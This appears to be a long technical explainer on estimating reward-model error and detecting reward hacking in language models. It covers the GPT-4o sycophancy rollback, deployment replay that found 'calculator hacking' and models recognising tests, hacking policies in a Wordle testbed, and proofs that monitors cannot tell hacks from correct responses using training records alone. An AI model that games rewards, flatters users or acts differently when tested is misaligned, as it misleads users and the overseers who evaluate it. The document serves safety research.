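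The researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a developer could not do in practice. But occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than action penalties, so their strength should be easier to set without the true reward.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask which policy does best if the true reward is the least favourable one with correlation r. In the same units as before, the worst-case gain is

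r Ĝ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Ĝ²).

This limit is never looser than the earlier one. In the running example it gives a true reward of 0.35, which is the exact value. It is exact because, with only three responses, a given mean, variance and correlation leave two candidates for the true reward, and the actual one is the worse of them.

The worst-case reward is unconstrained outside the base policy's support, so it can be arbitrarily bad there. A policy that optimised this objective perfectly would avoid states the base policy never visits. In practice, training relies on a classifier to estimate the occupancy ratio. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the implementation by Laidlaw and colleagues updated the classifier too few times, so the estimated ratios were too small and the trained policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. More classifier training substantially reduced those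 visits. Their error bound for the estimated ratio shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

In the same five environments, the robust method had better worst-case reward than the original method and remained competitive on true reward. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, the evaluation also used 1,000 possible true rewards drawn at each of several correlation levels. The robust policies had higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of levels. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did best when those features were right, but did less well when the true reward used features missing from training.

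The worst-case comparison favours the new method because the method maximises the quantity being compared. The evaluation also excluded trajectories that reached states the base policy had not visited, where a reward model is least trustworthy, and separately reported how often each policy visited such states. For the pandemic and glucose tasks, the classifier flagged no such states under any policy, but the researchers suggest that it may have failed to recognise rare ones.

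### New prompts, new tools and changing users

All these methods compare policies in a fixed environment. A deployed system's environment includes its users, and the policy's probabilities contain no information about what users will ask. The developer can also reweight the prompts, but this helps only if they know the new mix of prompts.

Write p for the prompts in the labelling pool and p′ for the prompts that arrive after release. The change in mean error from the labelling policy μ to the deployed policy π splits exactly into two parts:

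(E_{p,π}[e] − E_{p,μ}[e]) + (E_{p′,π}[e] − E_{p,π}[e]).

Policy weights address only the first bracket. Suppose a reward model overrates answers to requests for personal advice by 0.3 and all other answers by 0.02. If requests for personal advice grow from 5% to 20% of all requests, the mean error rises from 0.034 to 0.076, even though neither the policy nor the reward model has changed.

New tools cause a similar problem. Once a chatbot can search the web, its transcripts contain search results, but transcripts labeled before the change contain none. Users may also change what they ask in response to the policy. If a model gives warm, confident personal advice, people may ask it for more. The prompts then depend on the policy, so a sample from before release cannot represent them.

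### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, produced a failure of this general kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

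Before release, offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the user data.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

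The labels are a better explanation than poor overlap for why the A/B tests missed this. The tests sampled the new policy's own responses to real users, so poor overlap cannot explain the miss. But they relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the thumbs-up data was also part of the reward. A response that earned a thumbs-up by flattering the user would therefore look good in both training and the test. More users would have made the estimate more precise but no closer to the true reward.

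In a passage reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI said that when it updated GPT-4o it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It also said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI has published no figures for how often the updated model was sycophantic, so outsiders can't tell how much of the harm came from the new policy rather than the change in use.

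### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that uses real prompts without exposing users to the candidate model. The test takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate write the next response. A language model then grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. Because the candidate writes its own responses, this step needs no importance weights.

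OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecasts the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and makes retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts.

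A simple alternative to replay is to assume that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Its advantage was concentrated in the categories whose rates changed most, which developers most need to know about before release.

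The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from production had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with replays of GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of the change in prompts. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

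This suggests that prompt shift was modest between those releases. But the models were close successors, and the researchers warn against extending the result to large changes in what a model can do.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change the outside world. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost chance, once the simulator had the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool calls and read-only network access.

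Replay also reduces the distortion caused by models behaving differently when they detect a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

Replay can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. A behaviour that neither the grader nor the audit recognises as bad would also go unnoticed, as sycophancy did in 2025.

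Outside auditors lack the recent private conversations that make the method accurate. In a companion study, OpenAI used five of its models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues report an average error factor of 2.44 for WildChat, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so its prompts may not elicit failures that arise in current use.

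Replay cannot show how users adapt to a new model, because everything before the final response comes from a conversation with the old model and the test stops before the user can reply. A sycophantic model might gradually draw someone into relying on it, but each replay gives it only one turn. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a simulated user may not adapt as a real one would. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release. Volunteers can react to the new model over days or weeks, although they may not use it as the wider public would.

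## How well has reweighting worked on language models?

Reweighting has worked poorly on language models. In theory, it should do badly when responses are long and the policy has moved far from the labelled data. In the largest test so far, it failed even when the only change was to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

### A benchmark with five policies

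Landesberg and Narayan built this test from 4,961 opening prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. Five policies answered every prompt. GPT-5 scored each response between 0 and 1, and these scores served as the true reward. GPT-4.1 nano, a judge that costs about a sixteenth as much, scored the same responses and served as the reward model.

The labelling policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The four target policies were the same model and prompt with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing and unhelpful answers.

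The benchmark compared 13 estimators on samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 labels for 5% to 100% of them. It ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 16,250 runs. All but one estimator first calibrated the judge's scores with a curve fitted to the labelled responses. Only the direct and doubly robust methods used fresh responses from the target policies. The table shows averages over all sample sizes and label fractions.

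| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores, fresh responses | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge scores, fresh responses | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Self-normalised weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 94.1% | 0.026 |

Guessing would rank half of the ten pairs correctly. The unhelpful policy appears in four of them, so an estimator that always ranked it last and guessed the rest would get 70%. Neither purely reweighted estimator came close. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust method to do best, but with raw weights it did much worse than the direct method. With stabilised weights it matched the direct method, which needs no log-probabilities.

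Scores that rank well can still give unreliable confidence intervals. The raw judge scores put 91% of pairs in the right order, but none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the fitted curve contained the true value about 95% of the time.

None of the five policies was trained to score well with the judge, so the benchmark tests distribution shift without the extra error that optimisation creates. The calibrated judge might do worse on a policy trained against it.

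### A high effective sample size from nearly equal weights

The raw weights had an effective sample size below 1% of the nominal sample size for every target policy except the clone. Landesberg and Narayan stabilised them by replacing each weight with a value that depends only on the judge's score. They fitted one set of weights that rises with the score and another that falls with it, then blended both with a constant weight of one in the proportions that minimised variance. The effective sample size rose above 80% for every policy, but the ranking remained no better than chance.

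Part of the reason is that a procedure that minimises variance favours nearly equal weights. Equal weights return the labelling policy's own average, whatever the target policy is. A short calculation shows how little the stabilised weights could do. If the weights average one and the effective sample size is a share s of the sample, their standard deviation is √(1/s − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, reweighting can then move the average score by at most

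√(1/s − 1) × (standard deviation of the scores).

For the unhelpful policy, s was 0.846, so the first factor was 0.43. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.75 have a standard deviation of at most 0.43, so reweighting could lower the estimate by no more than about 0.18. Landesberg and Narayan put the policy's corrected value at about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others. Reweighting could not have produced the required shift of 0.27, whatever the individual scores were.

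The same calculation explains why the stabilised weights had such a small root-mean-square error. That column leaves out the unhelpful policy, and the remaining policies were about equally good, so an estimate close to the labelling policy's average is nearly right for all of them but can't rank them.

### The coverage-limited precision bound

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to coverage. They take a set T of responses that are typical of the target policy. Let α be the share of the target policy's responses that belong to T, and β the share of the labelling policy's responses that do. With n labels, the standard error of a reweighted estimate is at least

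σ · α/√(βn) · √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label noise within T, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies within T. Only about βn of the labels fall in T, so even a plain average of them has a standard error of σ/√(βn). That average then counts for a share α of the answer, and uneven weights within T add the final factor.

If T contains only C in the running example, α is 0.5 and β is 0.001. With 1,000 labels whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is at least 0.1. This bound counts only label noise, so it would be zero with perfect labels, but the actual standard error would still be 0.45.

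To turn the bound into a diagnostic, Landesberg and Narayan define T by surprisal, the average negative log-probability per token that the target policy gives a response. T contains every response whose surprisal is at or below the 90th percentile for the target policy's own responses, which fixes α at 0.9. They estimate β, which they call target-typicality coverage, as the share of logged responses that fall in T. They advise against relying on logged data when this coverage is below 70%, a threshold they chose so that about 5,000 prompts could reveal a difference of 0.02 between policies.

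| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Target-typicality coverage | Inflation of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9× |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 61× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 24× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 38× |

Only the clone passes, but low coverage of T accounts for little of the inflation in the last column. The factor α/√β is at most about 2.1, for the larger model. The rest must come from uneven weights within T, which were already visible in the raw effective sample size. Stabilising the weights removed both the unevenness and this warning sign.

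A policy can also pass this check when reweighting is hopeless. In the running example, the optimised policy gives A and C equally often, so both are typical of it. The base policy gives one or the other 70.1% of the time, just above the threshold. Nearly all of that is A, but the measure combines the two, so it doesn't show that the base policy almost never gives C. A high value is therefore only weak evidence that reweighting will work, though a low value is still a good reason to distrust it.

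### The test that caught the unhelpful policy

The direct method also went wrong on the unhelpful policy, whose answers the calibrated judge overrated. Landesberg and Narayan detected this by labeling the policy's own responses with GPT-5, averaging the residuals (label minus prediction), and testing whether the average was zero. The negative of that average estimates the mean error under the target policy, E_π[e].

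After correction for four tests, only the unhelpful policy failed, with an average residual of −0.31. It still ranked last, so a test of rankings alone would have missed the problem. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers and overrated them by 0.065 even after calibration.

The paper suggests 50 to 200 labels per policy for this test. If a policy fails, it advises developers to recalibrate on that policy's own responses or to report no absolute value. A judge whose errors cancel out on average could still pass. The test needs no importance weights, so its success is evidence for collecting fresh labels, not for reweighting.

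### Exact probabilities in a word game

Bad log-probabilities are another possible explanation for why reweighting failed in this benchmark. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the clone's uneven weights come from mismatched tokenisation, servers that return slightly different results each time, and rounding errors. They had already dropped 39 of 5,000 prompts because log-probabilities were missing or failed basic checks. Among companies that host open models, they found only one that reliably supports scoring a given response. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of bad log-probabilities from that of poor coverage.

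*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* removes this uncertainty by using a small version of Wordle. It is an exploratory study that one author posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, and its off-policy results come from a single random seed. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The player was a language model with half a billion parameters. It could choose from only 156 words, so the author could calculate the exact probability of every guess.

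The flawed reward gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones, and the true reward was higher the sooner the model solved the game. The author tried seven times to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning, but the hacking never lasted to the end of training, even without a KL penalty. The author then produced hackers by training models to imitate a scripted player that chases yellow tiles. The subtlest hacker solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the model it started from. Its flawed reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527, but its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer to win. Anyone tracking only the share of games solved would have seen an improvement.

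The logs contained 2,000 games by an ordinary policy that chose a word at random 15% of the time, so every available word had some chance of being chosen. The author used these logs to estimate each new policy's flawed score, then let each policy play to find the actual score. The last column shows how often the new policy chose a word that the logging policy would almost never pick except at random.

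| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated score | Actual score | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, slightly changed | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward, not hacking | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 2% |
| Degraded | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12% |
| Benign, much improved | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 1% |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 16% |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 15% |
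| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15% |

Before seeing the results, the author decided to treat any estimate with an effective sample size below 0.05 as unreliable. Above that threshold, the estimates in the table were within about 0.015 of the actual scores, so reweighting works when the policies are close and the probabilities are exact. Below it, some estimates were right and one was off by 0.12, and there was no dependable way to tell from the logs which were right. For two of the hackers, unnormalised estimates of 0.19 and 0.25 were far below the actual score of 0.52, which suggests that much of the hackers' play was missing from the logs.

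### Distance from the logs is not evidence of hacking

A collapse in effective sample size means that a policy has moved far from the logs, but it doesn't show whether the policy is hacking. All three hacking policies in this part of the study had an effective sample size of 0.00. The much improved policy's was only 0.03, even though its true reward was more than twice the logging policy's. The degraded policy did worse on both rewards, but its effective sample size did not collapse.

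The author also compared the subtlest hacker with a benign policy at a similar distance. Lowering the temperature of the slightly changed policy to 0.8 brought the variance of its weights to 0.84 times the hacker's and made the policy better at the game. The author then computed six diagnostics, including effective sample size and the largest weight, on 20 subsets of the logs. A diagnostic counted as specific to hacking if its correlation with the gap between flawed and true reward exceeded its correlation with the variance of the weights by 0.15. None of the six passed, though effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value against a required 0.50. Even a pass would have been hard to interpret, because the author estimated the gap with the same unreliable weights.

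The share of rare words separated the policies better. It was at most 5% for the benign policies, 12% for the degraded one, and 15% to 16% for the hackers. The subtlest hacker played about five turns per game, so it used a rare word in most games. The logging policy gave such a word a probability of about 0.001, so a single one can multiply a game's weight by up to about 1,000. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* presents the measure as a candidate pattern, not a detector. It would miss a hacker that exploited ordinary words and flag a good policy with unusual preferences. The author built neither kind of policy, and all the hackers came from scripted teachers that exploited the same flawed reward.

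### Forecasting when an estimate will be wrong

Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, try to predict the error of an off-policy estimate from the data and the target policy, whichever estimator the analyst uses. Their method, DataCOPE, trains an ensemble of reward predictors, typically 100 for small datasets. Each predictor gives a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. The variance of the combined prediction then splits into two parts:

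total variance = variance of the predictors' means + mean of the predictors' variances.

The first part measures disagreement, which more data could reduce, and the second measures noise that more data of the same kind would not reduce. A linear regression on held-out logs predicts the estimation error from the two parts.

On a breast cancer dataset, the two parts had correlations of between 0.71 and 0.94 with the actual errors of six estimators. On a diabetes dataset, the correlation was about 0.74 for all six. Sun and colleagues also used records of earlier liver transplants to evaluate an allocation rule that the United States adopted in 2002, and found a correlation of 0.71. For one group of patients in the records up to 2000, the disagreement was 1.8 times the average and the errors in the estimates were 1.3 times the average.

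These datasets are tables with few variables, and the regression learns from cases that resemble the logs. If the predictors all extrapolate in the same wrong way, their predictions agree and the forecast is too optimistic.

Sun and colleagues also report a language-model experiment on prompts that ask for help, using another reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models either on new labels for the current model's responses alone, or on those labels together with existing labels for other models' responses. Adding the existing labels helped when new ones were scarce, but made the reward model worse once there were enough new ones.

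### Reweighting the reward model's training

A developer who has only old labels can still change how much each one counts in training. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weights for this purpose, not to estimate the error. Their method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the base policy's responses.
2. Optimise the policy against it for 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Compute the weight of each old comparison under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with those weights.
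4. Continue optimising against the retrained reward model, with a KL penalty that now measures distance from the latest policy instead of the base policy.

The staged method repeats the last two steps without collecting new labels. In a small illustration with a two-dimensional action and exact weights, ordinary training improved the policy and then made it worse, while the staged method came close to the best possible policy in three rounds.

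For the language models, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied about 278,000 comparisons and evaluated the final policies. The table shows how often it scored a policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Staged method, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
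| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chats, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chats, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate of the smallest Pythia model rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on chats are about three points and come from single runs. They could be chance, because the one result with three runs, for the smallest model on summaries, had a standard deviation of two to three points.

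It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training had a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty gave 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain came from a change that involves no reweighting. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

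The weights were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues first capped each comparison's weight at 10 by mixing some of the new policy's probability into the denominator, then flattened it with the exponent of 0.001 described earlier, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. A comparison that was e⁵⁰ times less likely under the new policy still counted about 95% as much as one whose probability had not changed. Exponents up to 30 times larger also beat standard training, but the win rate did not steadily rise or fall as the exponent grew. The researchers did not retrain the reward model with equal weights in any ablation, so some of the remaining gain may come from switching to a newly trained reward model with somewhat different errors.

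The paper proves that a reward model trained with exact weights approaches the best one for the new policy as labels accumulate. This doesn't settle the matter, because the bound on the remaining gap is proportional to the largest weight. Flattening the weights brings the largest close to one, but the guarantee then no longer applies to the new policy's distribution.

### Why biased weights can help training but not estimation

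Flattened weights can be harmless in training because a weight changes how much an error on a label counts, not the label itself. Suppose the labelled data in the running example include response C with its true reward of 0.1. A reward model flexible enough to score every response separately would learn to score C at 0.1 whether its weight was 500 or 1.006. The weights matter only when reducing the model's errors on some responses increases its errors on others. Even then, flattened weights that slightly favour the new policy's responses could improve the result.

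An error estimate multiplies each error by its weight, so changing the weights changes the estimate directly. Raising the weights to the power 0.001 cuts C's weight from 500 to 1.006, and the reweighted mean error then averages about 0.0009, the same as under the base policy, instead of 0.45. The estimate would also look precise, because its standard error would be very small.

Training also allows an independent check on the weights. Ackermann and colleagues judged each final policy on its own fresh responses, so weights that made the policy worse overall would have lowered the win rate. An error estimate can be checked for bias only if someone labels the new policy's responses.

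## Can the error be estimated without new labels?

A developer who can't afford labels on the new policy's responses still has other data, including every response from the training run with its score, probability and gradient. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that none of this data can reveal the error unless the developer also assumes something about which responses are good.

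### Two worlds with the same training record

The proof concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic verifier, such as a set of unit tests, accepts or rejects each response. The verifier acts as the reward model, and its reward R(x, y) is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. The true reward c(x, y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so it can err only by accepting a wrong one, which they call a hack. The reward error R − c is then 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, and its mean is the probability of a hack, p_H.

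Suppose two worlds have the same prompts, verifier, initial policy and training algorithm. In the first, every response the verifier accepts is correct. In the second, some accepted responses are wrong, and the policy sometimes gives them.

1. Use the same random numbers for training in both worlds. Both runs then start from the same policy.
2. If the two records match up to some step, both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict, because R is the same function in both worlds. Both runs therefore make the same update, and the records still match after it. By induction, they match throughout training.
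3. A monitor is any procedure that takes the record and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Identical records lead to identical results. An alarm would be false in the first world, and no alarm would be a miss in the second.
4. Averaged over the random numbers, an alarm is equally likely in both worlds. The monitor's detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.

A longer record, more queries to the same verifier, or knowing that hacks exist doesn't help distinguish hacks from correct responses. For any world with both, there is another with the same record in which the hacks are correct and the correct responses are hacks. A monitor's classification of an accepted response is right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them. By the same argument, no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without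 also risking fewer correct responses. A KL penalty, for example, keeps p_H within √(KL/2) of its value under the reference policy, but it doesn't determine whether p_H rises or falls.

The running example has the same ambiguity. If C's true reward were 1.0 instead of 0.1, every score, probability and gradient would be unchanged, but the mean error would be 0 instead of 0.45. Old labels could distinguish the two cases only if they included one for C.

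The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every world consistent with the verifier. A monitor may still work on some tasks, because knowledge of the task can exclude some of those worlds. Someone who reads a program and notices that it only prints the expected test outputs is using such knowledge. The theorem holds even without the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response, since dropping it only adds possible worlds.

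### What a few audits change

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct, which rules out every world that disagrees with that label. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training itself. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance probability, which ordinary training follows, and h the gradient of p_H. Subtracting h from the update would discourage hacks, but it might also discourage correct responses, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore first removes the part of h that points along g:

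h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g.

Training then moves in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is orthogonal to g, the correction has no first-order effect on how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. Hacks become less common if λ‖h⊥‖² exceeds g·h.

To estimate h, the developer can audit a random share ρ of accepted responses and weight each hack found by 1/ρ. The estimate is unbiased if every accepted response has a known, non-zero chance of being audited. The guarantee applies to exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so the researchers also tested the method in ordinary training.

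A language model with half a billion parameters was trained to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The results table gives averages on test prompts across five training runs.

| Training | Share audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
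|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Standard | 0% | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Subtracting h | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Subtracting h⊥ | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Subtracting h | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Subtracting h⊥ | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With h⊥, auditing a quarter of accepted responses took 72 labels per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. Removing the part of h along g sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five of the 20 rounds was 85% with h⊥ and 66% with h.

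The conditions suited the method because the initial policy already solved 30% of the problems and more than half of its accepted responses were hacks. A few audits were therefore enough to find many hacks. If hacks had been as rare as C is under the base policy, 72 audits would have had only a 7% chance of finding one.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Without audits, a developer can estimate the error only by making assumptions. The most common label-free signal is disagreement within an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained for the same task. The developer trains several models with different random seeds or resampled data and puts their scores on a common scale. For each response, the developer uses the average score as the reward and the variance of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a version with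 ten scoring heads on a single Gemma 2B model, which together add only 20,480 trainable parameters.

The signal works only if the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each model's error into a part s that all the models share and an individual part uⱼ. If the parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(s) + Var(u)/J

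expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) Var(u).

Averaging more models shrinks the part of the error specific to each model but not the part they share, and disagreement between the models contains no information about the shared part. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other function of the scores can recover the shared part, because adding any amount h(x, y) to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. This is the two-world argument applied to numerical scores instead of verdicts.

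Optimisation can increase the reward models' error without changing their disagreement. In the earlier example, a reward model has 75% ranking accuracy, and its error and the true reward are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. If four such models share half of their error variance and best-of-64 selects by their average score, the mean error is 1.15, compared with 1.66 for a single model. Even with unlimited models, it would be 0.96. The expected disagreement among the four models is 0.375 for both the selected response and an ordinary one, because with normal errors the models' deviations from their average are independent of the average itself.

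Disagreement is more informative if the shared and individual errors grow in the same places, such as where training data is sparse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly makes this kind of assumption, that the size of the reward's misspecification is bounded by a function of the uncertainty, but it can't be confirmed from the scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and that both kinds did better than single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members had some error patterns in common. The theory in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) agrees, with guarantees for ensembles of unbiased reward models but not for shared mistakes.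 Ten heads on one model are likely to share even more errors, because all ten miss any quality that the underlying model fails to represent.

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether ensembles reduce the error, which is easier than measuring it. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones. In another test, judges chose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging five judges' scores instead of using a single judge reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer by 0.107 and led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often.

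*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy on the combined verdict of several evaluators. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, but with further training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The policy had apparently found wrong answers that the ensemble scored highly.

There is little direct evidence on whether disagreement tracks the reward model's error on an optimised policy. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several uncertainty methods and finds that the best one varies from case to case, but it deliberately excludes policies fine-tuned against the reward model. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's error.

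*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested disagreement in world models, which predict how an environment will change. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error when the models predicted one step ahead in familiar situations, but the ranking got worse as they predicted further ahead. Across pooled predictions from different steps, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. The equivalent for a reward model would be to test whether disagreement predicts the error any better than the number of training steps or the KL divergence does.

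### Last-layer uncertainty and distance from the training data

A Bayesian last layer gives an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. The developer treats the score as a weighted sum of the features φ(x, y) in the model's final layer and calculates how precisely the labels determine the weights. In the simplest version, the variance of a score is

σ²(x, y) = φᵀ A⁻¹ φ,

where A adds up the information that the labelled comparisons provide about each direction in feature space, plus a term for the prior. As in the earlier bound for linear rewards, the result is small when the labelled pairs often differed in the direction of φ. The variance costs little to compute, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes, requiring one pass through the model and one matrix–vector product. The same paper warns that the variance helps only if it tracks genuine uncertainty, and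 that standard training damages calibration by turning a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label.

This again assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. In the earlier case where C's features are the average of A's and B's, a linear reward model that was right about A and B would overrate C by 0.35, yet the variance of its score for C would be no greater than the average of the variances for A and B. More labels on A and B would reduce the variance further but not the error.

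Distance from the training data requires even less calculation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, take the reward model's internal representation h of a response and compare it with the average representation μ of the training examples:

distance = 1 − (h·μ)/(‖h‖ ‖μ‖).

Distance measures how unusual a response is. To use it as a sign of error, the developer has to assume that the reward model gets worse as responses become less typical. But an unfamiliar response may be easy to judge, and a familiar-looking one may contain a subtle mistake. A single average is also a crude summary of varied training data, because a response can be close to the average but far from every training example.

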